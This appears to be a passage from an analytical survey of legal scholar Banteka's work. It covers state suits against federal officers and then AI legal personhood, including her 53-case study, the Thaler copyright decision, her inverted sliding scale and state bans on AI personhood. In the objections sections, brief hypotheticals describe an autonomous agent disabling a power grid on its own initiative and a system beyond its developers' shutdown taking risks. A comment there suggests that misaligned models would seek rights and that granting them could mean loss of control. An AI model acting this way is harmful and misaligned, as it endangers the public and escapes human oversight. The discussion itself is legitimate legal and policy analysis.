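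But a better reading of Section 1983 would not help someone whose injury did result from federal authority. According to The Regulatory Review's *Federalism and ICE* (2026), the legal writer Noah Harrelson warns that courts may treat the task force as federal for the purposes of Section 1983, then refuse a federal remedy because the officer works for the state.

State legislatures have begun to act on one of Banteka's ideas by allowing suits against federal officers for constitutional violations. Just Security reported in August 2026 that more states had adopted such laws. The Justice Department is challenging the Illinois law under the Supremacy Clause. Conditions on cooperation with federal agencies look less vulnerable to legal challenge, because the federal government cannot compel states to provide police. A state could require a federal agency to accept local discipline and public disclosure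 before any of the state's officers joined a task force, though the agency could respond by working without them.

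## Artificial intelligence and legal personhood

Banteka's work on artificial intelligence, like her policing articles, starts from cases in which someone is harmed and the law may hold nobody responsible. In the AI cases, a machine causes the harm. Some scholars had proposed making the AI system a legal person, as the law does with companies, so that the system itself could be held responsible. Banteka examined this idea in a 2021 article and a 2024 book chapter, and she was wary of it in both.

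### How she came to the subject

The dates of Banteka's talks and teaching suggest that her interest in AI developed in the two years after her 2018–2019 visiting fellowship at Yale Law School. Between June and October 2020 she presented a paper, "Artificially Intelligent Persons," at Villanova, Yale's Information Society Project, the China University of Political Science and Law, and the University of Hong Kong. She taught her first course on AI and law at Villanova in 2020–2021 (Banteka, 2022). Her CV and her profile at Florida State University College of Law don't include her reasons for taking up AI.

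In the published article, Banteka thanks Joanna Bryson, who had co-written a 2017 paper on the legal problems of "synthetic persons". In a footnote to her explanation of machine learning, Banteka cites an article from her own international work, on network theory and global legislation, but network theory plays no further part in the argument.

### The responsibility gap

When an artificial entity injures someone, American courts usually look for a person who meant to cause the harm, or who could have foreseen and prevented it. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) explains that this search may fail with AI because a system that learns from data can act in ways that neither its designers nor its users intended or could foresee. Several developers may also have contributed to the system independently, making it hard to trace the harm to any one of them. This creates a responsibility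 gap, in which courts cannot readily hold any human legally responsible.

One of Banteka's examples is an art installation's shopping bot, which had $100 a week to spend and bought MDMA pills and a passport on the dark web. In another, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after classifying her as a bicycle, and the Arizona prosecutor decided not to charge the company. The Uber case shows a narrower gap than Banteka suggests, because the parties settled the civil claims out of court.

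The European Parliament asked the European Commission to draft legislation on "electronic personhood" as one way to close the gap. The AI system, its engineers and its manufacturers would have shared liability according to how autonomously the system had acted. A group of AI experts objected in an open letter that legal personhood for robots was inappropriate under any legal model.

Supporters of AI personhood usually point to the corporation. It can own property, sign contracts and commit crimes, and a court can hold it liable without holding its members liable. It also has fewer rights than a human being. For example, it cannot appear in court without a lawyer. Banteka concluded from this that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant in part. Opponents worry that a developer could use an AI person to avoid its own liability, since the law would separate the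 two as it separates a corporation from its members.

Banteka doubted that the law grants personhood on the basis of autonomy, intelligence or awareness, the qualities that scholars who favour AI personhood often rely on. Someone in a coma remains a legal person without being conscious. Infants are legal persons although they have few duties, and companies can be guilty of crimes although most people think they have no moral status. She also distrusted analogies between AI systems and companies, which are associations of people. She counted the reasons that judges had given instead of adding another theory.

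### Fifty-three cases

Banteka searched American decisions from 1809 onwards for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical entities". She excluded cases about fetuses and abortion, and stopped when further searches produced nothing new. Her final sample had 53 cases. She read the passages in which judges discussed whether an artificial entity was a legal person and coded each reason they gave. After merging overlapping codes, she had 32.

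Two reasons were much more common than the others.

| Court | Cases | Personhood based on a statute | Capacity to sue and be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Federal appeals courts | 8 | 50% | 25% |
| Federal district courts | 14 | 36% | 50% |
| State supreme courts | 9 | 33% | 33% |
| Lower state courts | 12 | 67% | 33% |
| All courts | 53 | 47% | 40% |

The percentages for capacity to sue add up to 20 cases, or 38%, so either the total or one of the court figures is off by one case. In another 15% of cases, judges considered whether a statute implicitly covered the entity. Autonomy came up in one case (2%), and the 32 codes include neither intelligence nor awareness.

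Banteka also highlighted a less common reason, that the entity consists of human beings. This reason appeared in a quarter of the lower state court cases. She concluded that courts still trace an artificial person's responsibility back to the people behind it. An AI system has no members, so she thought it would not meet this condition.

She found a flaw in the courts' reasoning, which she calls the circularity problem. An entity can sue, make contracts and receive constitutional protection because it is a legal person, yet judges cited these as reasons for deciding that it was one. She explains that corporations were already trading and litigating before the law had a clear account of them, so courts approved what they were already doing. Courts at the same level also used different lists of conditions for personhood in similar cases without explaining why.

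Banteka concluded that courts have approached personhood inconsistently and that their decisions do not support it for AI. She also concluded that the existing legal basis prevents courts from granting AI systems personhood and should make legislators pause before doing so.

The first fairly describes her sample, but the second goes further than a count of reasons can support. Her method counts a passing remark by a trial judge and the central reason in a Supreme Court ruling equally. The cases also concern older kinds of entity, such as companies and cities. Judges had little reason to ask whether these were intelligent, so the absence of that question does not predict how a court would treat a machine whose intelligence was the main argument for its personhood. In the one case she coded for autonomy, a lack of autonomy counted against the entity, which if anything supports personhood for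 autonomous AI.

The circularity problem also weakens her argument. If the capacity to sue results from personhood, an AI system's lack of that capacity is no reason to deny it personhood. A legal person also need not consist of human beings. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, counts ships among the nonhuman entities that are already legal persons.

Banteka finds that personhood usually comes from a statute, which makes her advice to legislators hard to derive from the data. A legislature could grant personhood to AI systems by passing a statute, whatever judges have said about companies. To show that it should not, Banteka would need to argue that the results would be bad, but she says the article does not do this because its method is to look back at existing doctrine. The data better support the narrower claim that a judge acting without a statute would have little precedent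 for treating an AI system as a person.

### The copyright decision

The US Copyright Office soon used the article to support roughly that claim. In November 2018 Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, and its Review Board upheld the refusal on 14 February 2022.

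Thaler had argued that companies can be authors under the rule on works made for hire, so an AI system could be one too. The Board rejected this argument for two reasons, both quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. A work made for hire requires a binding contract, which the Creativity Machine could not make. The rule also determines only who owns a work, and the work still needs a human author. According to Creedon's legal blog post *Copyright*, the Board cited Banteka's article for the statement that autonomous systems lack legal personhood and so are not "artificial persons".

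The citation is genuine, but it supported a secondary point. Thaler would have lost anyway because he did not claim that any human had contributed to the image. The Board also treated the machine's inability to make contracts as settled, although Banteka had listed the right to contract among the conditions that courts use circularly.

### The inverted sliding scale

Banteka kept presenting the article, most recently at the University of Maryland in 2024. By May 2022, her CV listed a second work on the subject. Cambridge University Press published it online in March 2024 as *Legal Personhood and AI*, subtitled "AI Personhood on a Sliding Scale", a chapter in a handbook on private law and AI.

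In the chapter, she rejects treating legal personhood as a yes-or-no question and describes a scale with two axes. One is the quantity and quality of an entity's rights and obligations, and the other is the level of the characteristics courts treat as relevant, such as autonomy, awareness and intentionality. On the view she considers prevalent, the two rise together, so a more autonomous AI system would have more rights and obligations.

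Banteka reverses the scale, so that more autonomous systems receive less legal personhood. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a review on the online forum LessWrong that misspells her name, quotes her as writing that the bundle should be "narrower the more they exhibit these characteristics". She reasons that if the most autonomous systems had the fullest personhood, they would be liable for their own acts, and the companies that built and used them might escape liability.

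The reviewer illustrates the difference with two attacks on a local power grid. A chatbot with little autonomy tells a user how to take down the grid, and the user does so. A highly autonomous agent disables the transformers on its own initiative. Under the ordinary scale, the chatbot's developer could be liable for the advice, while the agent would have enough legal personhood to shield its developer from liability. Companies would then have a reason to release the more dangerous product and less reason to test it. Under the inverted scale, the agent has very little personhood and its developer pays for the damage. The reviewer thinks the chatbot's developer would be protected under this scale, which would leave companies freer to release simple tools.

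The result is attractive for the agent but odd for the chatbot. A chatbot owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless the law also required it to have assets or insurance. A responsible human is also easiest to find when the tool is simple, and in this case it is the user who attacked the grid. Banteka's proposal makes more sense as a limit on what autonomous systems may receive. The quoted passages do not require the law to give a simple tool any personhood, and without it the developer would remain subject to ordinary liability rules.

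Denying the agent personhood removes the developer's shield, but the victim's claim could still fail. If the victim must prove that the developer could have foreseen the attack, an unpredictable agent produces the same responsibility gap that Banteka described in 2021. Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault, would close much of that gap. Her 2021 article mentions strict liability, but only to show that the law can hold someone accountable without moral blame. The inverted scale needs a rule like strict liability to produce the result in the power-grid example.

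The chapter mostly extends the earlier article. In 2021 Banteka had already described corporate personhood as a limited bundle and treated autonomy and intelligence as matters of degree. The chapter adds the argument about consequences that the article left out, which gives legislators a better reason for caution than the case count did. It also revises the article's conclusion that AI systems and legal personhood were incompatible, leaving room for partial personhood, at least for systems with little autonomy. The more a system has of the characteristics that courts in her sample almost ignored, the less personhood it may have under the chapter's approach.

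### Objections to the scale

The LessWrong reviewer calls the inverted scale the best framework available but raises several problems. A developer may be bankrupt or dead while their system is still causing damage. The system's maker may be unknown or may be another AI system. In each case, the victim's claim under the scale is against a defendant who cannot pay or cannot be found.

These cases are serious, but the ordinary scale does not solve them either. Making the system a legal person would help the victim only if the system had its own money. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would help under either scale, and a fund could pay even when nobody knew who had built the system.

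Banteka acknowledges in the chapter that developers may be unable to control highly autonomous AI. The reviewer also suggests that if developers remain liable for everything done by a system they can no longer shut down, the system could take risks knowing that they would bear the cost. This assumes that the system cares who pays. Unlimited liability has a clearer effect on developers, who can decide not to release a system they might be unable to stop. But it has little effect once the system is out of their control, because a company that already owes more than it can pay loses nothing more when the damage grows.

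A more fundamental objection concerns AI welfare. Some researchers think that AI systems may soon have interests that matter morally. If they do, the inverted scale could give the fewest rights to the systems with the strongest claim to them, since awareness is one of the characteristics that narrow the bundle. The reviewer also raised the practical concern that a highly capable system would have no reason to respect a legal order that treated it only as property. In a discussion that Banteka did not join, a commenter replied that almost any imperfectly aligned model would want rights, and that granting them to capable models could increase the risk of losing control. The reviewer agreed that there was a risk but thought that some protections might make models easier to align.

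Her account of personhood partly answers the objection. If the bundle is divisible, a legislature could protect an AI system from mistreatment without letting it take over its developer's liability. Infants, for example, already have legal protection but few duties. But the inverted scale, as she states it, narrows rights and obligations together. To meet the objection fully, she would have to separate them, so that awareness strengthened a system's claim to protection while autonomy limited its power to shield others from liability.

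### The bundle view and state bans

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind also treat personhood as divisible, a bundle of obligations that societies can separate and assign to solve particular problems. They would let a legislature make an AI agent answerable for its contracts, for example, without first deciding whether it is conscious. Banteka shares this view of personhood, but she would be most reluctant to extend it to highly autonomous agents, for which such arrangements might be most useful.

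Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) is closer to Banteka's conclusion. He separates instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as accountability and efficiency, from inherent ones, such as moral worth, and finds that neither kind is yet sufficient to justify personhood for AI. Banteka's scale deals almost entirely with instrumental reasons, which makes the welfare objection difficult to answer.

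Several state legislatures have gone further than Banteka's advice to pause. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that rules out personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a similar list. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Its count includes North Dakota's 2023 law, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the bill's prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person".

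Tennessee is the newest addition. Its legislature had passed a personhood bill by 20 April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. But in June, The Regulatory Review still listed the Tennessee bill as pending, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Ohio bill would also declare that AI systems are not sentient, according to the Ohio Legislature's summary, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

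Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and a Senate committee then approved it. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a new law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations, so the bill had probably not become law by then.

These laws fit Banteka's finding that personhood usually depends on statute, but their sponsors had different concerns. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman argues that such laws conflict with the leading theories of personhood because they deny personhood to AI and animals but keep it for corporations, which are also not human.

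For highly autonomous systems, a ban and the inverted scale have nearly the same effect, since neither lets a developer shift liability to its AI. A ban also prevents the limited grants of personhood that the bundle view would allow, such as letting a simple trading program hold a small fund to pay for its errors. The Idaho and Utah provisions only deny AI systems personhood, so someone injured by an AI system there still has to find a human or a company to sue and a rule that makes them liable.
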